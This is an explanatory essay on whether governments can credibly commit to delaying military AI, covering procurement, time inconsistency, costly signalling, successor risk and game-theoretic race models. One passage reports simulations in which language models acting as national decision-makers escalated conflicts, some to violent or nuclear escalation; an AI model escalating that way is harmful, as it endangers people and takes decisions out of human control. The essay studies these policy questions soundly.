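# Can governments credibly commit to delaying military AI for long-run safety?

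## What a commitment to delay military AI would involve

Military AI is the artificial intelligence that armed forces use, from office software to weapons that find their own targets. Some governments, researchers and campaigners want armed forces to delay using parts of it until the technology is safer. For example, a defence ministry might promise not to field an AI targeting system for ten years, or until the system passes stated tests. Over those ten years, the ministry would write ten budgets, probably change ministers several times, and see its rivals buy similar systems. For the promise to be credible, others must have reason to believe, when the ministry makes it, that it will hold despite these pressures.

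Political scientists call a promise a credible commitment when others can expect it to be kept because keeping it will still be the promiser's best or only choice when the time comes. If the ministry promises to wait until a set date, others can easily check that it has, but the date has no connection with safety, since the system may be ready in year three or still dangerous in year eleven. A promise to wait until the system passes certain tests ties the delay to safety, but its credibility depends heavily on who writes and marks the tests. President Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 sets a standard that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum also brings testing in-house, so the government that wants the system also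 tests it. Nor can a system be tested for being "robust" until someone specifies an acceptable failure rate.

### Four kinds of system

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reviews the systems that armed forces own or are developing, and argues that an objection to one kind often fails against another. Similarly, a reason to delay one kind often doesn't apply to another.

Administrative tools draft documents and plan maintenance and supply. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, intends to give three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models through a platform called GenAI.mil. Delaying better office software by ten years would make hardly anyone safer. The plausible delay here is a few weeks for security checks on each new model, and even that is hard to reconcile with the department's order to deploy the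 latest models within 30 days of public release. Maintenance software deserves more care, since a wrong prediction can leave a faulty part in an aircraft.

Analysis and decision aids sort intelligence and suggest what to do about it. According to Wood and colleagues, Israel's Lavender database scores people on their phone records, social-media links and changes of address, and ranks them as possible targets. Horowitz and Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, argue that such aids are not weapons. Leaders first decide to start an operation, then commanders and their staffs choose targets, perhaps with AI help, and finally an operator uses a weapon, which may or may not be autonomous. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) treats the spread of modern AI into these operational settings as more urgent than autonomy, and cites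 reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude model in the Iran war through a system called Maven. Delaying tools already used in a war would mean freezing or withdrawing them. It would also be hard to define which tools the delay covers, because a program that an army bought to summarise intercepted calls might start nominating targets after a software update, with no new purchase for anyone to notice.

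The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Patriot missile system and the US Navy's close-in guns have been in service since the 1980s and can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human, so a promise to hold back "autonomous weapons" needs to specify which existing systems are exempt. Some weapons can also operate autonomously but are not permitted to. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can complete a mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Altius in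 arguing that choices about use matter as much as engineering, and notes that only doctrine and policy keep some capable weapons semi-autonomous. Delaying autonomy in those weapons means withholding permission to use it, which a later order could grant.

Nuclear command is the network of sensors, communications and procedures through which a leader would order a nuclear strike. A ten-year delay makes little sense there, since handing the decision to AI would still be dangerous after ten years. The American defence act for fiscal year 2025 allows AI in early warning and strategic communications but reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision. That is closer to a standing prohibition than to a delay. Its weak point is that a president with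 minutes to decide would be relying on information from an AI-assisted warning system.

### From requirement to field

A new weapon usually starts as a requirement, in which one of the armed services describes a task it cannot do and what a system would have to achieve. Planners include it in the defence budget, and the legislature approves the funds, normally every year in the United States. A programme office then awards a contract, and the winning company builds prototypes, which engineers test against the specification. In operational testing, ordinary troops then try the system under conditions similar to combat. If the results satisfy the responsible officials, they approve full production, and units train on the system and take it into service. Software also needs an authorisation to operate, which is an official's permission to run it on military networks. A ministry could attach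 its promise to any of these steps, for example by refusing the requirement, leaving out the money, writing a clause into the contract or withholding the last approval. The earlier it stops the process, the longer a successor would generally need to undo the decision, because more of the system would still have to be developed.

Deployment means putting a system into operational use, as distinct from researching, building or testing it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control can restrict any of these activities separately. A promise that runs until a system passes its tests has to allow research and testing, because a system must be built before it can be tested. The ministry may therefore own a working system long before the promise expires, and its rivals will know that. The boundary between testing and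 deployment is also becoming less clear. The Department of War now wants to measure success by "continuous field experimentation", with new AI in operators' hands and feedback within days. A unit that experiments with a targeting tool during a war has deployed it, even if its commanders call this a test.

Real programmes do not follow the textbook order either. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, gives two American examples. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet took 25 years to get from conception to first operational deployment. On the V-22, an aircraft with tilting rotors, schedule pressure led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members.

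These cases are a reason to distinguish chosen delay, in which a government holds back deployment until a set date or until a safety condition is met, from unplanned slowness caused by procurement, budgets or technical trouble. Someone who sees only that a weapon has not arrived cannot tell the two apart. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, counts eight bottlenecks that the US military must get through to adopt AI at the speed it wants, with autonomous drones as the example. Waiting behind those bottlenecks does not make a drone safer, and the wait ends when money or reform arrives, whether or not anyone has fixed the safety problem.

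### The arguments over delay

People who want delay worry about systems that nobody has properly tested. Machine learning fails in ways that older software does not, and Scharre cites a 2019 assessment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found the Pentagon's methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Wood and colleagues illustrate the gap with a South Korean anti-tank missile, whose maker advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames of target images. That would be less than ten hours of film, though the frames are probably selected stills, so the comparison is rough. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) calls for military AI to meet risk thresholds like those engineers developed for nuclear power, where the risk analyst Chauncey Starr proposed an upper bound of about one death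 a year per ten thousand people. AI has no agreed equivalent, so the ministry's "stated tests" have no pass mark.

Supporters of delay also fear that each side will automate to keep up with the other, until fighting moves too fast for political leaders to follow or stop. Scharre compares this with high-speed trading, which has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading, but no regulator has authority over states. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models act as national decision-makers. All five escalated, and most produced rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. Role-play is a weak guide to how a model would behave as a staff tool used by officers. The models are also long out of date, though a later study of twelve newer models had similar results.

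The opposing view is that delay itself endangers safety because a rival that does not wait gains ground. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* offers some support, citing a Washington consultancy's estimate that China now spends more each year on military equipment than America does, though that comparison covers all equipment, not just AI. The US National Security Commission on AI, which Scharre quotes, expected Russia and China to field systems with less testing than American ones. If so, a pause by the more careful state would leave military AI to less careful ones. Armed forces also learn by using systems, and some faults appear only when troops use them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

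The argument from learning works well for office software and probably for cheap drones, where failures are frequent and mostly survivable. It is much weaker for escalation between nuclear powers, where there are few trials to learn from.

Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race, but that believing in one could do harm. He used a definition that requires military spending to grow by more than 10 per cent a year, compared with a normal 4 or 5 per cent, and found no such growth. American spending on AI research and development was about $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Leaders who thought they were in a race might still cut testing to win it, so he advised governments to avoid the phrase "arms race".

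Five years later Hegseth used it in the Pentagon's official strategy, a memo in which he also wrote that "speed wins". He listed test and evaluation, along with contracting and hiring, among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in statute, including requirements for safety tests. According to Lawfare, this drive may leave a new framework for assessing AI, which Congress wrote into law, less concerned with safety than the statute suggests. *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026) puts the Pentagon's spending on the rapid adoption of new technologies in the tens of billions of dollars. That category is broader than the one behind Scharre's $5 billion, so the figure doesn't prove there is an arms race by his definition. The Pentagon also now has an organisation with an interest in fielding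 autonomous systems. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), and by early December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The belief that worried Scharre has become policy, though none of this shows that officials have skipped a particular test.

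### Who has to believe the promise, and why they might

A defence ministry's promise to delay military AI has three audiences. The ministry's own successors need a reason to keep the promise, or an obstacle to undoing it, more than they need convincing. Rival states want to check what the armed forces can actually do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that good verification could let a country be cautious without fearing that an adversary would gain by cutting corners. The legislature and the public can punish a government that breaks the promise, but only if they find out.

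Four tests follow from what these audiences need: whether the promise is specific, whether reversing it would hurt the government, whether outsiders can observe if the government is keeping it, and whether it is likely to outlast the people who made it. A recent promise shows how demanding these tests are. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

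On specificity, Bessent gave two versions in one sentence: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A leader who orders an operation and leaves every later choice of target to machines has plainly broken the first but arguably kept the second, since a human took part at the start.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could reassure rivals about a decisive lead in AI, distinguishes costly signals from foreclosure guarantees. A costly signal is an expense or penalty that shows a government's intentions or changes its incentives. A foreclosure guarantee is a step that makes the promise difficult or impossible to break. The ministry in the example would send a costly signal by paying for a large testing centre, and would come nearer to foreclosure by never building a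 production line. Bessent spoke of other safeguards but described neither a costly signal nor a foreclosure guarantee.

Compliance is harder to observe for AI than it was for missiles. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside, by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who recount the case, find no comparable method for AI. Satellite images cannot show whether a human approved a strike, and an Altius drone looks the same whether or not its owner requires that approval.

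Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Bessent named no treaty or statute that would keep the agreement in force after that. The next president, who will have had no part in making the agreement, may see little to gain from keeping it.

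## Theory: why officials undo their predecessors' promises

A new president may cancel an agreement on military AI because it looks like a mistake. But officials also abandon promises they made themselves and still think were wise. Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency: the plan that looks best today will no longer look best to whoever has to carry it out.

### Why the best choice changes

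The standard account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They call a policy consistent if it is the best choice in every period, given what has already happened and given that later officials will choose in the same way. They showed that such a policy can leave society worse off. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, and announces that it will not build dams there. Builders know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be worth the money. So they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build dams and levees. A law against building on the flood plain would have avoided the expense of both the houses and their protection.

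The problem arises because people act on what they expect the government to do later, but when the time comes, the official in charge has no reason to care how the decision would have affected those earlier expectations. Kydland and Prescott stressed that this happens even when officials weigh the whole future correctly. It doesn't require a clash of interests either, since Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it arises even in a society of identical households.

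Doubt about a government's promise to delay military AI can help end the delay. Arms companies build these systems, and a company that expects the ministry to give in will develop its targeting system anyway, perhaps with its own money. After a few years it has a working product and a factory with employees, which makes the system cheaper to buy and more painful to refuse. If the company had believed the promise, it would probably have invested in something else.

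Short-sightedness makes a promise to wait harder to keep. Suppose an official has a present bias of one half, which means counting today's gains and losses in full and all future ones at half their value. Fielding an AI system brings a gain of 10 on the day it enters service and a harm of 16 some years later. When the official plans a year ahead, both are in the future, so they count as 5 and 8, and the official prefers to wait. On the day itself, the gain counts as 10 and the harm still counts as 8, so the official prefers to field the system despite having learned nothing new about it.

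A penalty for breaking the plan could prevent this, but how large it must be depends on when it comes. A penalty imposed the same day has to exceed 2. If it comes later, for example at the next election, the official counts it at half its size too, so it has to exceed 4. An official who expects to have left office before anything goes wrong might count the harm at only a quarter of its size, or 4, and an immediate penalty would then have to exceed 6.

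Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, argued that people in this position can gain by giving up some of their freedom. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites his paradox that a government may need the ability to limit itself in order to constrain an opponent. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy believes that it will fight. A ministry that delays military AI has to bind itself mainly so that it doesn't reverse the delay later. In the example, the official who plans ahead sees fielding as a net loss of 3, and so should be willing to give up as much as 3 for a way to rule it out.

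### A chain of successors

A ten-year delay will usually outlast several officials, and each successor can reconsider it. If each keeps the delay with probability p, and their decisions are independent, it survives n handovers with probability pⁿ. If each successor is 80 per cent likely to keep the delay, it has only about a 41 per cent chance of surviving four handovers. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, each successor would have to be about 97 per cent likely to keep it.

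A promise can also weaken because officials expect their successors to break it. Kydland and Prescott discuss earlier models in which each generation does what it thinks best, given what it expects later generations to do. A minister who is sure that the next one will field the system has less reason to accept the drawbacks of waiting.

A larger penalty for ending the delay, such as lost votes, cancelled contracts or angry allies, raises p, the chance that a successor keeps it. Suppose that each successor's gain from ending the delay is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10, and that each ends it only if the gain exceeds the penalty. A penalty of 8 then gives a p of 0.8 and a 41 per cent chance that the delay survives four handovers. Raising the penalty to 9 increases p to 0.9 and the chance of surviving four handovers to 66 per cent. A modest increase in the penalty has a large effect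 because it raises the chance of survival at every handover.

Some promises are very easy to reverse. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is an internal rule, and a presidential instruction was enough to reopen it in June 2026. The president gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. Officials tend to leave existing arrangements alone, and a delay that has lasted six years may seem more normal than one that has lasted six months. If p rises from 0.80 to 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 over the four handovers, the delay has a 58 per cent chance of surviving them all. But pressure to end the delay could also build as the technology gets cheaper and rivals adopt it. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the chance of survival is 17 per cent.

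Successors also face the same events. Suppose a calm decade and a dangerous one are equally likely, and each successor keeps the delay with probability 0.95 in the calm decade and 0.65 in the dangerous one. The average is still 0.8, but the chance of surviving four handovers is now about 50 per cent, because the failures cluster in the dangerous decade. An outsider who saw the delay survive all four could conclude that this was probably the calm decade, and put the chance of surviving a fifth at about 90 per cent. So a delay may deserve more trust as it ages, though this is little help to a rival who has to decide at the beginning.

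Officials tend to leave the default in place. A busy minister will probably let a delay run if it stays in force until someone repeals it, but will let it lapse if it depends on a clause that the legislature must renew every year. The Pentagon's order to deploy new AI models within 30 days of release makes fielding the default, since an official now has to decide to wait.

### Making a promise expensive to break

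In 1997 James Fearon distinguished two ways governments use costs to make others believe them, tying hands and sinking costs. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) distinguishes four, based on when the government bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does next. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies all four to AI and includes a case study of military AI.

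A government ties its hands by arranging to face a penalty only if it breaks its word. CSET's examples include policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test AI models. The 2023 American Political Declaration on military AI was a weak case. Britain, Japan and others joined it, but CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) notes that it is not a binding treaty, so the main penalty for ignoring it is embarrassment. Even that penalty may be small. *Demonstrating Restraint* expresses doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit.

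Sunk costs are those that the government pays at the start and cannot recover, such as the large investments in testing facilities that CSET mentions. These investments are ambiguous evidence of a commitment to delay, because a ministry that wanted to field AI as fast as possible would also want good test ranges. Once it has built them, the money is gone whether or not it delays, so the spending doesn't affect its later decision.

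Instalment costs fall due later, whatever the government does. CSET gives sustained verification of AI systems as an example. Similarly, a ministry might promise to fund yearly inspections of its drone units. Quek observes that some of these promises are time-inconsistent. A successor can cut the inspectors' budget, so the ministry would need to tie its hands on that funding as well.

A government pays reducible costs in advance but recovers some of their value if it does what it said it would. Most of Quek's examples involve threats. A state that builds bomb shelters, for instance, would suffer less in a war, so its threat to fight is easier to believe. CSET's examples include investment in more interpretable AI models, whose workings people can examine. A ministry that had paid for such a model would recover more of the cost if it then did the careful testing that interpretability makes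 possible.

Quek tested the four methods on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that X's signal had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | When X pays | Does it depend on what X does? | Rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
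|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, X pays only if it backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | At the start | Yes, X recovers the cost if it follows through | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Of the four types of cost, only reducible costs made the threat more believable at the low level of 2. For instalment costs, even the difference between 0 and 10 could easily have been chance. If this holds for promises of restraint, a ministry gains little from a low-cost pledge. It may not hold, because participants judged a threat of war by an invented country, not a promise to go without a weapon for ten years. The ratings at zero cost also differ considerably between the four versions, probably because of their wording, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

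### When the people change after the signal

Theories of signalling generally assume that a government has fixed intentions, called its "type", which outsiders cannot see. A good signal reveals them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest) argues that this assumption fails for governments because new people take office and the aims of those already there change. The paper calls this "type shift".

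Their model concerns restraint in using very powerful AI rather than delay. The United States first signals that it would not use such AI to overwhelm other states. A rival then decides whether to attack before the United States obtains the AI. If the rival does not attack, the United States obtains the AI and chooses whether to exploit it. When the government's type is fixed, tying hands can work only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as an aggressive government's gain from doing so. Sunk costs fail because an aggressive government has even more to gain from the rival's trust and will incur them too.

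Type shift makes the conditions harder to meet. Let q be the probability that a restrained government turns aggressive after the signal, V the rival's loss if that happens, and c the rival's loss from fighting now. Holding back exposes the rival to an expected loss of q times V, so it stays peaceful only if q is no greater than c/V. If V is ten times c, the rival will accept at most a 10 per cent chance of type shift. Above that threshold, the promise fails even if everyone in the present government is sincere and the rival knows it.

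The United States may be a recent example. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the country promoted its declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, but that by February 2026, under a different president, it was among the states that had refused to sign a joint declaration at a summit on the same subject. The refusal suggests that the 2023 declaration was a poor guide to what a later administration would do, although it did not break that declaration, since the two were different documents.

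The arithmetic of type shift also applies to delay, since it doesn't require the AI to be especially powerful. If a delay has a 0.8 chance of surviving each handover, it has a 59 per cent chance of ending early over four handovers, and a rival who would suffer from that should use this figure as q. The argument about the size of the temptation applies less well. Patell and Guest worry that a decisive lead would shift power between the rivals so far that any ordinary penalty would look trivial. A better targeting aid is worth much less than world dominance, so the threat of a lost election or a cancelled contract might be enough to protect a delay. However, delay makes the armed forces do without the weapon from the first day, whereas restraint in use lets them keep it.

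Patell and Guest make four institutional proposals. The first is to appoint people with a record of restraint, though Patell and Guest admit that such people might behave differently once they had the new power. Type shift also weakens this proposal most, since appointees leave. The second is to write down how the government may use its AI systems, with audits if anyone removes a safeguard, limits on who can use the altered version, and a public process for changing the rules. A ministry could do much the same for a drone like the Altius, which has an autonomous mode that is not permitted. Lifting the restriction would then require several officials and leave a record.

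Third, Patell and Guest suggest ending reporting waivers for AI-derived weapons in Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's arrangements for its most secret projects. The defense secretary can waive normal reporting for some of these programs and inform only a handful of people on the congressional committees. Ending the waivers would also help maintain a delay, because Congress cannot object to the end of a delay that it doesn't know about. By contrast, the Pentagon's current Barrier Removal Board has the power to waive requirements.

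The fourth is to give Congress more say before a first strike, though they warn that the wording needs care. A 2014 bill defined "significant conflict" as combat by members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-enabled weapons might fall outside that definition because it could end sooner and involve no troops. A law delaying military AI could fail in the same way if it covered only the purchase of new weapons, because a software update could make an existing weapon autonomous.

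They also describe more speculative devices. The United States could place AI chips in another country, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its promise. This is a reducible cost that could last indefinitely, but it is hard to imagine the Pentagon agreeing to it for the sake of a delay. A more practical model is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party reported serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A legislature could apply the same principle by cutting off a programme's funding unless an inspector certified each year that the ministry was still observing the delay.

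### Handing the decision to a board or a test

Governments have dealt with time inconsistency in monetary policy largely by delegating decisions. A politician who wants growth before an election may tolerate inflation, so many countries let an independent central bank set interest rates. For military AI, the equivalent would be a safety board with long fixed terms and the sole authority to end a delay. In the earlier example, a board member who counted future harm in full would compare 10 with 16 and wait. Reversal would be harder because a minister who disagreed would have to overrule the board openly or change the law.

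The comparison with central banks has limits. Anyone can look up the inflation rate, but most evidence about a weapon's reliability is secret, so the public could not easily tell whether the board was doing its job. Ministers also appoint the board's members, so type shift can reach it through new appointments. Elected leaders are responsible for defending the country, so they would find it hard to give an unelected board the last word during a war. Existing American reviews are not independent in this sense, because the reviewers belong to the department that wants the weapons. Directive 3000.09 calls for senior officials there to review certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding, according to SCSP (2025), an American technology-policy group.

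The two reviews could still serve as checkpoints for an if-then commitment. In the basic form described in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), a developer whose AI model has a certain "tripwire" capability must delay deployment or development until certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards are due when tests show that the model is getting close to the capability. One attraction is that people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can agree on what to do if it does.

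His main example is a model that could help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon. Developers do not want that capability, and their tests are usually easier than the real task, so a model that fails an easy test is probably safe. With military AI, however, the ministry wants the system to find and attack targets and needs to know whether it does so reliably, so passing an easy test proves very little. A useful military condition would specify the error rate, the kind of terrain and the enemy countermeasures, and require test data that the contractor had never seen.

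AI companies have tried such commitments on themselves. The best-known was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set out the safeguards required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The company dropped the pause pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) described the new version as the result of more than two years of learning what worked. Many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

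The pledge failed while Anthropic's founders were still in charge. It was also easy to reverse, since the company had written the policy and could rewrite it. Less than two months later, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking abilities, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes. So an organisation can hold back without a binding pledge, but outsiders could not have relied on this beforehand. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that companies agree on limits together, with safeguards required before each step up in capability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. That would answer the complaint about competitors if the competitors joined.

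### The value of being able to change course

Binding a successor helps only if the successor would otherwise choose badly. An article in War on the Rocks raises the question of whether policymakers should bind themselves to stricter standards when AI could give their adversaries decisive advantages in war. The evidence about safety may change too. Suppose tests in year three show that the harm from the system in the example is 4 instead of 16. Fielding is now better by 6, even for someone who does not discount the future, and a fixed ten-year delay forgoes that benefit.

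This is a strong argument against fixed dates but a weaker one against commitment in general. Kydland and Prescott noted that a rule can depend on later observations. A ministry could promise to wait unless independent tests put the expected harm below a stated level. If the tests did so by year three, fielding the system then would keep the promise.

The delay needs an escape clause for emergencies, and using the clause must carry a large enough burden to discourage excuses. In the example, the official gains 2 by fielding on an ordinary day. If fielding in a real emergency brought an immediate gain of 30, and the later harm still counted as 8, the official would gain 22. Any immediate burden between 2 and 22 would therefore stop the official on an ordinary day but still allow fielding in the emergency. The burden might be a public statement of reasons, a vote in the legislature within 30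 days, or the automatic return of the delay after six months. It will not work if the official can avoid it by keeping the decision secret.

Somebody also has to decide whether there is an emergency. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's post on Anthropic's change, points out that the old policy had always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Anthropic itself would judge whether this escape clause applied. A defence ministry would be tempted to write the same clause about its rivals, and its own intelligence service would supply the evidence.

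## Theory: when rivals can hold each other to a pause

A ministry would have less reason to use an escape clause if its rivals were waiting too. Two states could agree to delay military AI together, each threatening to end its own delay if the other cheats. Whether that threat works depends on how much a state gains by cheating and how soon the other finds out.

### The race as a payoff table

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives a numerical example of the problem. Two countries, a leader and a follower, are developing the most capable AI, and each can pause or advance. The table shows the leader's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

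| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, but the leader gets more by advancing whatever the follower does: 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the follower pauses, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the follower advances. The follower faces the same choice. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both countries advance and get 1.0 each unless they can detect cheating and respond to it.

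To calculate these payoffs, Gan assumes that each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and gets half of that control if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country that advances alone has an 80 per cent chance of receiving the full 5, so its expected payoff is 4 minus 0.8, or 3.2.

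If advancing alone were more dangerous, a mutual pause could hold without inspectors. With a chance of catastrophe above 34 per cent, advancing alone would be worth less than the 2.5 from a mutual pause, so each country would rather pause as long as the other did. But a country that expected its rival to advance would still do better by advancing, so a race could also persist. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) has a similar result for companies: when disaster is likely enough relative to profits, each wants to stop only if its rivals stop. If they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will give up first. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a model of states and superintelligence, self-interest can also favour a moratorium, depending partly on how much the winner gains.

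Most military AI carries far less than a 34 per cent chance of catastrophe. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model how the level of risk changes the problem. Developers who skip safety precautions work faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. If skipping precautions makes them 1.5 times as fast, the group does better without precautions when the risk of disaster is below about 33 per cent. Above about 78 per cent, competition favours taking precautions. Between those levels, everyone would be better off with precautions, but competition leads developers to skip them. For weapons, this middle range probably starts at a lower risk, because an accident can also harm the rival and bystanders.

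Han and colleagues propose that developers choose whether to pledge to act safely, on condition that the other side pledges too. Only those who break a pledge face punishment, which slows their progress. In the model, this improves safety in the middle range without discouraging useful risks elsewhere. Between states, the nearest equivalent might be cutting off the offender's chip supply, though someone would first have to discover the breach.

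Detection does not have to be certain to deter cheating. Suppose a country that catches its rival cheating in time restarts its own programme, so that both get 1.0. If the chance of this is q, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q on average. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating is no better once q reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. The threat to restart is credible with these payoffs, since the victim gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait. The required chance of detection is lower when there is less to gain by cheating. If successful cheating were worth only 2.7, as it might be for a slightly better targeting aid, a 12 per cent chance would be enough.

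### When power is expected to shift

The balance of power may shift during the pause even if these payoffs stay the same. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains why a state may reject a bargain that would benefit both sides, even if neither misjudges the other. War destroys part of what the two states are fighting over, so some division always leaves both better off than war. But a state that is getting stronger cannot credibly promise to accept that division once it can demand more. If the expected shift in power is larger than what the two would save by not fighting, the declining state does better to fight now. Unlike type shift, this commitment problem can arise without any change in either state's aims.

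In Powell's simplest case, patient states fail to reach a bargain if Δ(1 − d) is greater than d, where Δ is the expected rise in one side's chance of winning a war and d is the share of the prize that war would destroy. A rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough to prevent a bargain if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, but no rise is large enough if it would destroy half or more. Nuclear powers are therefore unlikely to fight each other for this reason alone, but a declining state might take less destructive measures, such as sabotage or leaving the pause.

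The speed of the shift matters too. Powell discusses states that bargain over territory that affects who would win a war. If each concession changes the odds only slightly, they can keep adjusting without fighting, but a large jump can end the bargaining. Maintenance software probably changes the balance gradually, while a sudden improvement in finding submarines might change it abruptly. A state that expected its rival to make such an improvement just after the pause would have little reason to join.

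An advantage from striking first creates the same problem, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, bargaining fails if attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by at least about 6 percentage points and being attacked first lowers it by the same amount. Weapons that can find and hit many targets before the enemy responds could increase this advantage, which would make pausing them more valuable but also harder to sustain.

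### What rivals learn about each other

If a pause collapses, the two states are left in a race, and inspections during the pause may affect how dangerous that race is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, and at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

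With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ of 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. It rises because two teams that discover they are close will cut safety to get ahead. Halving the enmity reduces the last two figures to 19 and 23 per cent. Adding teams usually raises the risk, which is 60 per cent with five teams that know nothing.

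In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck, with a parameter called decisiveness that sets how much a lead improves a state's chances of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and 73 per cent when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a state's chances more. Public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is high, much as Armstrong and colleagues found, but safer when decisiveness is lower.

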